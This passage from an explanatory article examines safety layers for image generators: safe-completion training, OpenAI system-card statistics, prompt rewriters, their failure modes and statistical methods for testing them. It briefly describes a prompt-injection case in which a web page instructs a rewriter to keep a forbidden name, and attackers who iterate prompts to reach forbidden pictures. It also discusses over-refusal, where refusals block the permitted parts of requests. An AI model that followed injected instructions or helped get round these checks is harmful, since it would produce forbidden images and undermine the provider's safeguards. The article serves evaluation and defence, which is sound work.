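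The figures also vary by subject. On 364 red-team conversations about erotic content, refusals lowered the unsafe rate from 2.9% to 2.1%, a difference of about three conversations, and raised over-refusal from 8.8% to 11.6%.

A refusal blocks the permitted parts of a request along with the unsafe ones. A model that drew only the permitted parts might prevent the same unsafe pictures and leave fewer people with nothing. DALL·E 3's rewriter tried to do this by following written instructions, while OpenAI used training for Images 2.0's thinking mode.

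### Safe completion

The training method comes from OpenAI's work on chat models. Refusal training teaches a model to either answer fully or decline, depending on whether the request looks harmful. This works badly for dual-use questions, where the same information could serve a student or a criminal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training the model to aim for the most helpful answer that is still safe, whatever the user's intent.

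The model is first trained on examples to reason about the written policies, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then rewards helpful answers and penalizes unsafe ones in proportion to how serious the violation is. An answer can earn the helpfulness reward by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, for example by pointing to a safe alternative.

One simple reward of this general kind multiplies a helpfulness score *h* by a safety score *s*, each between 0 and 1:

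reward = *h* × *s*

Suppose someone asks for a realistic news photo of a fire at a named hospital where there has been no fire. Each response's score is its helpfulness times its safety, using invented values here. The photo would be fully helpful but unsafe, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, so it scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A drawing of firefighters at an unnamed hospital might score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the model learns to prefer the drawing.

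A graded penalty can also wrongly favor borderline answers. A slightly blurred photo with the hospital's name removed might score 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, giving it a reward of 0.56, higher than the drawing's. Whether a model learns to produce such answers depends on how steeply the penalty rises for small violations.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* tested this training in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5 with the older o3. In both, the models trained this way were safer on dual-use prompts and much more helpful, and their failures were less severe. The controlled experiments are the better evidence, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. OpenAI was still using the approach in October 2026, when its system card for two chat models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, had one section on safe completions and another on safe completions for users under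 18.

A chat answer can include an explanation of what was left out, but a picture usually can't, so the user depends on the chat model to mention the change. The Images 2.0 card doesn't specify whether thinking mode mentions changes. A silent change would have the same drawbacks as DALL·E 3's silent substitutions.

### Images 2.0, one layer at a time

In its test of Images 2.0 on 3,112 adversarial prompts, OpenAI also counted how many the prompt check and the image check would each have caught alone. A separate model graded each picture, and the verdict was based on the consensus of ten judgements.

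Thinking mode produced far fewer violating images than standard mode, but the prompt check and the image check each caught a smaller share of them. The prompt check's recall fell from 77.2% to 47.8%, the image check's from 87.3% to 76.9%, and their combined recall from 96.1% to 87.5%.

OpenAI published the counts for each check, so we can estimate how many violating pictures would reach users if only some of the layers were working. In standard mode, for instance, the image check missed 87 of the 685 violating pictures. With no prompt check, those 87, or 2.8% of the 3,112 pictures, would have reached users.

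| Checks in operation | Violating pictures shown, standard mode | Violating pictures shown, thinking mode | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 6.7% | 70% |
| Prompt check only | 5.0% | 3.5% | 30% |
| Image check only | 2.8% | 1.5% | 45% |
| Both | 0.87% | 0.84% | 4% |

Thinking mode prevents more than two-thirds of the violating pictures when there is no other protection, but almost none of those that users would have seen when both checks are running. It is therefore most valuable as a backup. If the image check failed, about 5.0% of the pictures from prompts like these would violate policy and reach users in standard mode, compared with 3.5% in thinking mode.

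Like the table's first row, many published tests of rewriters on open generators compare rewriting with no protection at all. Jeon and colleagues measured a reduction from 49% to 24% for the universal prompt optimizer, but the reduction could be very small in a service that already has a good filter and output check.

The table also understates what users gain. The checks would have blocked 21% of the test pictures in standard mode, but under 6% in thinking mode. The share of prompts that led to a picture within the rules rose from 78% to 93%. An honest user whose request happened to conflict with a rule would probably prefer that picture to an error message.

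OpenAI counted any picture that didn't violate policy as safe, even if it had little to do with the request. A model that answered every forbidden prompt with an unrelated, harmless picture would have scored perfectly. The card doesn't measure intent preservation or, unlike the 4o addendum, over-refusal, so it can't show whether thinking mode kept the permitted part of a request or how often it changed requests that were already harmless.

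The comparison is also not a clean test of rewriting. OpenAI credits safe completion for the drop in violating pictures, but thinking mode also reasons at greater length, searches the web and uses other tools. OpenAI would have to test thinking mode without safe-completion training to isolate its effect.

The layers also don't protect everyone equally. When Images 2.0 came out, free users had to rely on the other checks because only paying users could use its reasoning features, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*.

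### Chance and repeated prompts

The residual rates are based on only 27 failures in standard mode and 58 in thinking mode. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true rates reasonably consistent with the data, are 0.60% to 1.26% for standard mode and 0.65% to 1.08% for thinking mode. The two rates differ by 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way, so thinking mode might nearly halve the residual rate or increase it by almost as much. The data rule out a reduction as large as the 70% drop in violating pictures.

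The fall in recall is much too large to be chance. The checks missed 3.9% of violating pictures in standard mode (interval 2.7% to 5.7%) and 12.5% in thinking mode (interval 9.8% to 15.8%).

These intervals treat every picture as independent, which isn't quite right for thinking mode. Its first run on the 3,112 prompts produced so few violating pictures that OpenAI ran the same prompts again, for a total of 6,944 pictures. Two pictures from the same prompt are likely to have the same result, so the second adds less information than a picture from a new prompt would. If repeats always gave the same result, the data would be equivalent to only about 3,112 independent pictures, and the interval for thinking mode would widen to between 0.57% and 1.22%.

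Two full runs would give 6,224 pictures and three would give 9,336, so the total implies that some prompts contributed more pictures than others. This hardly matters if OpenAI repeated a random selection, but if it favoured prompts that had already produced violations, the true violation rate in thinking mode would be lower than 6.7%. OpenAI doesn't specify in the card how it chose the prompts to repeat.

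The card gives only the totals, but both modes started from the same prompts, so OpenAI could also compare them prompt by prompt. That would show whether the two modes failed on the same requests, and it would probably narrow the margin of error.

### Why the remaining pictures were harder to catch

In thinking mode, 58 of 6,944 attempts produced a violating picture that the checks missed, more than three times as many as a provider might predict by multiplying the failure rates. Thinking mode made violating pictures on 6.7% of attempts, and the checks missed 3.9% of violating pictures in standard mode, which gives a predicted residual rate of about 0.26%, or 18 pictures. The prediction is too low because it assumes that violating pictures are as easy to catch in thinking mode as in standard mode.

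The two checks themselves come closer to independence. If they failed independently, the share of violating pictures that both missed would be the product of their separate miss rates:

- standard mode: 22.8% × 12.7% = 2.9%, compared with an actual 3.9%
- thinking mode: 52.2% × 23.1% = 12.0%, compared with an actual 12.5%

In standard mode, this means 27 joint misses instead of an expected 20. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. In thinking mode, there were 58 joint misses instead of 56, which is no evidence of overlap. This is encouraging because stacked trained models may share weaknesses. The more serious overlap here is between the checks and the transformation that comes before them.

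OpenAI's counts also show which violating pictures thinking mode prevented. The table scales its results to 3,112 pictures, the number in the standard-mode test.

| Checks that caught the violating picture | Standard mode | Thinking mode, scaled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 469 | 78 | −83% |
| Prompt check only | 60 | 22 | −63% |
| Image check only | 129 | 82 | −36% |
| Neither | 27 | 26 | −4% |

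Thinking mode removed 477 violating pictures, and the checks would have stopped all but one of them. The largest reduction was in pictures that both checks caught, which were presumably the most blatant.

This pattern fits the simplest explanation for the lower recall, which is that safe completion removed many of the easy cases and left the hard ones. The checks may not have become worse.

A partial cleanup could also hide the problem from the prompt check. If the thinking model removes the most obvious words from a request but keeps the idea, the new prompt may look harmless and still produce a violating picture.

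Knowing which text the prompt check read would help to separate these explanations. The card describes one check on the request before it goes to the image model and another on all the text the image tool receives, but doesn't specify which of them the prompt-check figures measure. If the check read the user's original words, a partial cleanup could not have affected it, because those words were the same in both modes. Its lower recall would then mean that thinking mode's remaining violations came mostly from requests that the check classifies as harmless. If the check read the model's version, a partial cleanup could explain much of the drop in recall.

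Neither account fully covers the image check, which looks at the finished picture. Thinking mode may also produce violations that are harder to see. It can look up facts and turn a short request into a picture with dense text, where the violation may lie in the information in a label. A bioweapons expert reviewed infographics from Images 2.0 and judged that, in limited cases, they were accurate enough that they might help a novice with a harmful task. OpenAI responded by applying a biological safety policy, adapted for images, to everything that enters or leaves the model. The card doesn't report which mode made those infographics, but a layer that adds accurate detail can make both harmless and dangerous pictures more useful.

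Grader errors could also keep the two residual rates close together. If the grader wrongly marked 0.5% of all pictures as violations, the checks would correctly let those pictures through, but OpenAI would count them as misses. They would account for about 16 of the 27 misses in standard mode and 35 of the 58 in thinking mode. A consensus of ten judgements removes many random errors, but it wouldn't help if the grader consistently misread a rule.

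Finally, the count weights every violation equally. If safe completion makes failures milder for pictures, as it did for chat answers, then thinking mode's 58 misses may be less harmful on average than standard mode's 27. Harm could then fall even if the residual rate stayed the same. Milder violations would also be harder for the checks to catch, which would fit the lower recall.

The selection of hard cases is probably the largest factor, because the reductions in the table are greatest for the pictures that were easiest to catch. But the card does not include enough evidence to tell which of these explanations are true, and several may be. OpenAI could learn a lot by having people review the 85 missed pictures, along with the prompt that the image tool received for each.

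### Images 2.5 and 2.6

The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, dated 8 September 2026, covers two models, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI tested both on prompts designed to produce violations and compared them with Images 2.0.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

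The residual rate fell by a third for Sunburst and by a seventh for Flare, but neither fall is statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes and measures how likely chance alone is to split them at least that unevenly. For example, if a new model fixed 20 failures and introduced 10 new ones, that likelihood would be about 10%, above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

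For both models, safe pictures increased significantly and blocked requests decreased significantly. As with thinking mode, most of the change came from requests that the checks would otherwise have blocked. Flare's share of safe pictures rose by 4.2 points, while its share of violating pictures shown fell by only 0.23 points.

Results for particular subjects are much less certain. In the extremism category, the residual rate fell from 2.56% to zero, but those percentages fit a set of 39 prompts, which would make the whole improvement one picture. For sexual content, the rate fell from 2.07% to 0.52%, which would be a change from four pictures to one if the set had 193 prompts. OpenAI also made 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number, so about three would cross the 5% significance threshold by chance even if nothing had changed.

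The service still depends heavily on blocking for sexual prompts. Sunburst produced a safe picture for only 10.4% of them, the same share as Images 2.0, and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. If a rewriting step was active in this test, it rarely turned a sexual request into an acceptable picture. By contrast, about 90% of political prompts led to a safe picture.

Comparisons are safer within a card, where the models faced the same test, so these results should not be read as a continuation of the April figures. The residual rate for Images 2.0 is 1.64% in the September card, nearly twice the 0.87% or 0.84% in its own card. Different prompts, different grading or a change in the safeguards could explain the gap.

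The September card also no longer separates blocks by the prompt check from blocks by the image check, so readers can't repeat the layer-by-layer calculation. A request that the prompt check stops never becomes a picture, so some blocked requests might have produced something harmless. If every block was correct, the safeguards caught about 95% of violations for Sunburst and about 93% for both Flare and Images 2.0. The true recall could be lower.

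OpenAI says language models now screen requests before generation, whereas the April card mentions only classifiers. The service also now examines uploaded pictures and prompts together to find malicious edits, so a request to put two people in the same room could get a different answer depending on who is in the photographs.

The September card doesn't discuss rewriting. It mentions neither thinking mode nor safe completion, and it doesn't report whether a language model revised the test prompts. Three years earlier, the DALL·E 3 card gave examples of prompts before and after rewriting, compared several configurations of the rewriter and described faults such as over-grounding. The Images 2.0 card has only a few sentences on the subject, in its description of thinking mode, and no example of a transformed request. Rewriting may be as common as before, but outsiders have much less evidence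 about how well it works.

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI released Images 2.6, which can also make short animations. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for it that covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. The September results don't automatically apply to the new version, because the output check has to inspect many frames in an animation instead of one picture. The faster model can also finish a low-quality image in as little as six seconds. At that speed, a two-second rewriting step would add a third to the wait, so the delay would matter more than it did when OpenAI decided that a second rewriting model for DALL·E 3 wasn't worth the added time.

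## Where rewriting layers fail and how to test them

The services described so far used rewriting for different purposes and had different problems. The table compares them and SPOT, the research system that searches for the nearest safe prompt.

| Case | What the rewriter changed | Could it be turned off? | Who could read the new text | Checks afterwards | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
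| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, 2023 | Names, styles, brands, unspecified people; added detail | No | The user, by clicking on the picture | Output check | Descriptions still identified people; unwanted people and attributes appeared |
| Gemini app, February 2024 | Probably people's ethnicity and gender | No | Nobody outside Google | Not disclosed | Historical figures of the wrong ancestry; refusals of harmless requests |
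| DALL·E 3 on Azure | Names, characters, harmful content; added detail | No | The developer | Filter on the new text; output check | Developers could not keep their exact wording |
| Imagen and Veo 2 on Vertex AI | Added detail | Yes | The developer, for prompts under 30 words | Separate safety filters | Poor results from complex prompts on one Imagen model |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, thinking mode, 2026 | Requests for forbidden pictures | By using standard mode | Not disclosed | Checks on the inputs and the finished picture | The remaining violations were harder to catch |
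| SPOT, 2026 | Prompts it rated as risky | Yes | Anyone running it | Image-safety judge | Grim subjects became cheerful |

Most of the problems in the last column are damage to harmless requests, but this doesn't mean that rewriters rarely let forbidden content through. Anyone can recognize a picture of a Black founding father as a mistake and share it, while someone who gets a forbidden picture has little reason to report it. Usually only the provider can count such cases.

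### Six kinds of failure

A rewriter can keep forbidden pictures from users only under six conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold. It has to receive every request and apply the provider's rules regardless of any instructions in the request. It has to change every part of the request that matters, and change it enough that the generator no longer draws the forbidden thing. Any filter that approves the new text has to interpret it the same way the generator does. The rewriter also must not introduce new problems.

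Suppose a poster app forbids pictures of living politicians, and a recognizable senator appears on one of its posters. The developer looks up the request and might find any of the following:

- There is no rewritten prompt, because one part of the app sends text directly to the generator.
- The senator's name is still in the rewritten prompt, because a web page that the rewriter consulted contained an instruction to keep it. This is prompt injection.
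- The senator is in a photograph that the customer uploaded, which a text rewriter can't change.
- The name is gone, but the prompt still mentions the senator's state, hairstyle and most famous speech.
- The prompt contains a nickname that the filter treats as an ordinary word and the generator associates with one face.
- The customer asked for any politician, and the rewriter added details that happen to fit this one.

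Each cause needs a different repair, even though the posters may look identical. A stricter rewriter, for example, wouldn't fix the direct route and might make the invented details worse. An output check that recognizes the senator could catch all six, but it wouldn't show which part of the app to fix.

It is easy to overlook requests that skip the rewriting layer, because a service can offer several ways to reach the same generator. OpenAI let its testers use DALL·E 3 through both ChatGPT and the API, and warned that the two had some different safeguards and could give different results. The examples in its system card come from ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about how the API behaves.

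### Words drawn inside pictures

*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the text requested in an image is an insult, a slur or a sexual term. Its benchmark, ToxicBench, combines 218 prompt templates, such as one for a little panda holding a sign, with 437 offensive words, each paired with a harmless word of similar meaning. All four open generators tested drew the offensive words easily.

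Kumar and colleagues argue that detecting and rewriting such prompts isn't enough. Some words are offensive only in a particular scene, so a text classifier lets the prompt through without a rewrite. Anyone who runs an open generator on their own computer can also leave out the rewriter. But Kumar and colleagues didn't test a rewriter, and their point about open generators doesn't apply to a hosted service.

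One tested check on the finished picture used software to read any words in it and passed them to a toxicity classifier. Another was the standard Stable Diffusion image filter, which was built to detect offensive scenes.

| Generator | Offensive words caught by reading the text | Caught by the image filter |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 90.8% | 46.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 76.4% | 33.2% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 60.6% | 34.3% |
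| SDXL | 49.7% | 27.5% |

Kumar and colleagues used the toxicity classifier to choose these words, so it recognized all of them in the prompts. It missed between 9% and 50% of them in the pictures, where a small spelling mistake could stop the software from recognizing a word that a person could still read.

Some of the missed words were probably too garbled to offend anyone. In a user study, people recognized about 79% of the unmodified pictures from offensive prompts as unsafe. Newer generators also tend to spell better, which should make their text easier for software to read, so the lowest figures in the table are probably too low for a current service.

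To solve this, Kumar and colleagues retrained the parts of the generator that draw text. The share of offensive pictures that people recognized fell from 79% to 27%, but recognition of harmless words also fell, from 83% to 55%. A company that sells posters could not accept that loss. It would do better to check the words before the generator draws them, while the spelling is intact, and to show the checker the scene description too.

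Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* that harmful meaning in text meant to be drawn in an image can survive rewriting by a language model and affect the rest of the picture.

### Meanings that depend on the place

A rewriter may also leave harmful content unchanged because it fails to detect the harm. A gesture, a number or a piece of clothing can be ordinary in most countries but an insult or a political code in one. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son et al., 2026) contains 10,709 prompts of this kind from six regions. The prompts are based on documented sources, and a native speaker from the region confirmed that each was harmful there. The benchmark also includes 2,648 control prompts whose harm is clear without local knowledge.

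A language model then scored each described scene from 0 to 10 for a particular type of harm, once in the role of an expert on the region with a paragraph of regional knowledge, and once with neither. Scores on the culture-specific prompts averaged 7.74 with both and 6.92 with neither. On the controls, the averages were 6.63 and 6.65, so the expert role had not simply raised scores on all prompts. In a separate check on the East Asian prompts, the expert's scores averaged 7.67 with the right regional knowledge, 7.45 with none and 7.16 with knowledge about Europe.

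A gap of 0.82 points doesn't translate directly into decisions to block or allow a picture. Jang and colleagues also tested the text and image filters on five open generators. The filters let through 96.3% of a sample of the culture-specific prompts, but they also let through about 88% of the controls, so most of that failure has nothing to do with culture. Llama Guard 4, a moderation model from Meta, blocked slightly more of the culture-specific prompts than of the controls (54.4% against 50.5%).

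CuRSE-Bench tests judges and filters, not rewriters, and all its prompts are in English. Rewriting could help if it happened to replace a specific gesture with a generic one, but a rewriter that adds details to improve quality might also add a gesture that is offensive in another country. An operator could test for both effects by running the prompts with and without rewriting and asking reviewers from each region to judge the pictures.

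### Running the same requests with and without the rewriter

The most important test of any rewriting layer is to compare results with the layer on and off. To do this, an operator needs to log each request at every stage, including the user's message, any uploaded picture or web page, the rewritten prompt, the exact text the generator received, each check's decision, the finished picture and what the user saw. The log should also include the version of every model and set of instructions, or nobody will be able to reproduce a failure after an update. Logs of real requests contain private material, so an operator should keep fewer of them than logs of test requests and delete them sooner.

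During the test, the filters and output checks can record what they would have blocked without actually blocking it, much as OpenAI did for Images 2.0. An operator then needs only two runs, one with rewriting and one without, to estimate how any combination of layers would perform. The test has to exclude requests for child sexual abuse material, since creating the pictures would be a crime in many countries. For those requests, the operator can test only the stages before generation.

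Comparing runs with the rewriter on and off mixes the effect of the safety rules with the effect of the added detail. A third run, in which the rewriter improves the description but has no safety rules, would help separate the two. If that run is nearly as safe as the full version, the safety rules are contributing little.

Testers should score the finished pictures as well as the rewritten text. The model that grades the pictures should be different from the one the service uses to check its output, because otherwise both may miss the same pictures and make the service look safer than it is. People should review a sample of its grades, including those for pictures it rated acceptable.

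The choice of test pictures can also hide a large improvement. After a set of changes, OpenAI's "racy" content classifier caught 50 of 64 difficult pictures, up from one. On an easier test set, the share it caught barely changed (88.9% before, 88.1% after), while false alarms fell from 22.3% to 10.4%. A tester who compared only the share of violations caught in the easier set would have kept the worse classifier.

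False alarms matter for rewriters too, so the test needs many harmless requests. Some should be ordinary, and some should look risky but be allowed, such as a boxing match or a medical illustration. The test should also include requests with a historically settled answer, such as a picture of a medieval king, and requests that specify an ethnicity, because Gemini failed on both kinds.

A single score for how well a picture matches its prompt doesn't show which details the rewriter lost, so testers can list what each picture must contain before the test begins. For the poster of the Marlowe sisters' bakery, the list might include four women who look related, a ribbon, a bread knife and a shopfront from 1962. Reviewers can then tick off each item without seeing the rewritten prompt, because they might accept a substitution as reasonable if they had read it.

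### Repeats, translations and new models

The same request can be rewritten differently each time, so testers should send each request more than once. If a request fails 10% of the time, a tester who sends it once has a 90% chance of missing the problem. The tester would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure (0.9^29 ≈ 0.05).

Repeats are useful for finding unstable requests, but they add less to an estimate of the overall failure rate than new requests do. A common approximation for the number of independent results that a test is worth is

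effective number = *n* × *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *n* is the number of requests, *m* is the number of attempts at each, and *ρ* is the correlation between two attempts at the same request. If 500 requests run five times each and *ρ* is 0.5, the 2,500 pictures are worth about 833 independent ones. A sensible compromise is to run every request a few times and a random subset many more.

Treating related prompts as independent can also make weak evidence look strong. CuRSE-Bench's culture-specific prompts come from only 1,452 documented meanings, with about seven prompts for each. Jang and colleagues divided their results into 60 combinations of region and type of harm. They found 42 significant differences when they counted every prompt separately but only 23 when they grouped prompts with the same underlying meaning, and they rely on the smaller number.

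Requests with the same meaning should get the same treatment, and testers can check this without deciding what the right treatment is. In metamorphic testing, a software engineering method, they change an input in a way that should not affect the result and count how often the result changes anyway. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) applied this method to products that detect harmful speech, using 14 types of change. The highest error rates for the five commercial products ranged from 16.7% to 51.1%. The researchers designed the changes to make harmful audio harder to detect, so these rates are much higher than ordinary use would produce.

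For an image service, the variants can be paraphrases and translations. A bilingual person should check each translation, since an error could change the meaning enough to justify different treatment. The test also needs pairs of prompts that should be treated differently, such as a German soldier in 1943 and a German soldier today, because otherwise a service that returned the same picture for every prompt would pass.

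Translations of the same request can get different results by chance. If a service refuses a request 20% of the time in every language, two attempts will get different results 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The tester therefore has to check whether results differ more often between translations than between repeated runs of identical wording.

The operator has to rerun the whole test after changing the rewriter, its instructions, the generator or a check. Switching models can even remove the rewriting step. Microsoft states that a model that doesn't return the "revised_prompt" field has no prompt transformation. A developer who moved from DALL·E 3 to such a model lost the rewriter's safety edits along with the descriptive details it added, and might not have noticed if the pictures looked good.

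### Deciding whether a difference is real

Suppose an operator runs 500 prompts designed to produce violations, once without the rewriter and once with it. Each prompt either produces a violation or doesn't in each run, so it has four possible outcomes.

| | Violating picture with rewriter | Acceptable picture with rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| **Violating picture without rewriter** | 20 | 10 |
| **Acceptable picture without rewriter** | 2 | 468 |

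Of the 500 prompts, 30 produced a violating picture without the rewriter (6.0%) and 22 did with it (4.4%). McNemar's test, which OpenAI used for Images 2.5, is based only on the 12 prompts whose result changed. The rewriter prevented a violation on ten of these and caused one on each of the other two.

If the rewriter made no difference, each of the 12 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like 12 coin tosses. There are 2^12 = 4,096 possible sequences of tosses. Of these, 1 has no tails, 12 have one and 66 have two, for a total of 79. An equally uneven split in the other direction would be just as surprising, so the test doubles the count:

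*p* = 2 × 79 / 4,096 ≈ 3.9%

This is below the usual threshold of 5%, so chance is a fairly unlikely explanation. A test that treated the results as coming from two unrelated sets of prompts would give about 25%, because differences in difficulty between prompts would add variation. Pairing the results removes that variation and takes no extra work, as long as the operator saves the result for each prompt and not only the totals.

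The test can't detect a difference when very few results change. If five prompts change and all five improve, *p* is still 2/32, or about 6%. At least six have to change before any result can be significant. The apparent one-picture improvement on extremism prompts in the Images 2.5 test therefore could not have been significant. "No significant difference" in such a small category doesn't mean the two models are equally safe.

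An operator should run the same comparison on harmless requests and count how many the rewriter spoils. Statistical significance doesn't determine whether the rewriter is worth using. Eight fewer violating pictures from 500 hostile prompts might not justify spoiling 5% of ordinary requests, especially if an output check would have caught most of the eight.

If each prompt is run several times, the operator can calculate its failure rate in both configurations, then count how many prompts improved and how many got worse. The coin-toss calculation can then be applied to those counts. Counting each repeat as a separate prompt would exaggerate the evidence.

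### When nothing fails

A test with no failures is good news, but it doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is the solution to

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If no events occur in *n* trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 500 trials, that limit is about 0.6%. To show that fewer than one request in a million fails, an operator needs about three million trials without a failure.

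When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining medical studies, recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. For an image service, thoroughness depends on the grader. With a perfect grader, a clean result in 500 trials allows a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%. If the grader recognizes only 80% of violating pictures, that limit rises to about 0.75% (0.6% divided by 0.8).

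The trials also have to be independent. If the 500 pictures came from only 50 prompts, and each prompt always gave the same result, the test would count as only 50 trials and the limit would be about 6%.

OpenAI's tests of public figures in DALL·E 3 show why the source of the prompts matters too. None of the 500 prompts written by GPT-4 produced an image of a public figure, while about 0.7% of the difficult prompts from real users did. If the true rate were 0.7% in both tests, 500 prompts would produce no public figures only about 3% of the time. It is more likely that the GPT-4 prompts were easier to stop because they asked for public figures more explicitly. The limit of 0.6% therefore applies only to prompts like those GPT-4 wrote.

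### What a fixed test set can't show

Even a correct limit on the average failure rate is a poor guide to how often someone who chooses prompts deliberately will cause a failure. An average of 0.6% could mean that every prompt fails on 0.6% of attempts, or that 0.6% of prompts fail every time and the rest never do. Ordinary users would have a similar experience in both cases, but in the second, someone looking for a failure needs to find only one bad prompt and can then reuse or share it.

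A fixed test estimates the average of *u*(*r*), the chance of a violating picture, over the rewrites of a chosen set of requests. An attacker, however, looks for a request that makes this chance as high as possible. Adding more prompts of the same kind makes the estimate more precise, but the test may still miss the requests most likely to produce a violating picture. OpenAI accordingly limits its Images 2.5 findings to a fixed adversarial test set and the models and safeguards it evaluated.

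Scores on a fixed set of test prompts also improve over time as developers fix the failures it reveals, even if similar prompts outside the set still fail. An operator can reduce this problem by hiding some prompts from the people who tune the system and replacing those prompts regularly. But even the hidden prompts don't adapt to the service's answers, as an attacker's would.

To measure how well a rewriting layer resists attackers who adapt, the operator has to hire people to act as attackers. They should work on a closed copy of the service that gives the same feedback a real user would get. Each tester can receive a list of forbidden pictures to try to produce and a limited number of attempts. The useful results are how many of these pictures the testers produce and how many attempts they need. If rewriting raises the typical number of attempts from 5 to 50, it has made misuse slower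 and easier to notice, even if the testers still succeed eventually.

That gain depends on someone watching for repeated attempts. For biological misuse, OpenAI combines automated detection with human reviewers and suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern. An operator could place a few of its own testers in normal traffic and count the attempts they make before the monitoring team notices.
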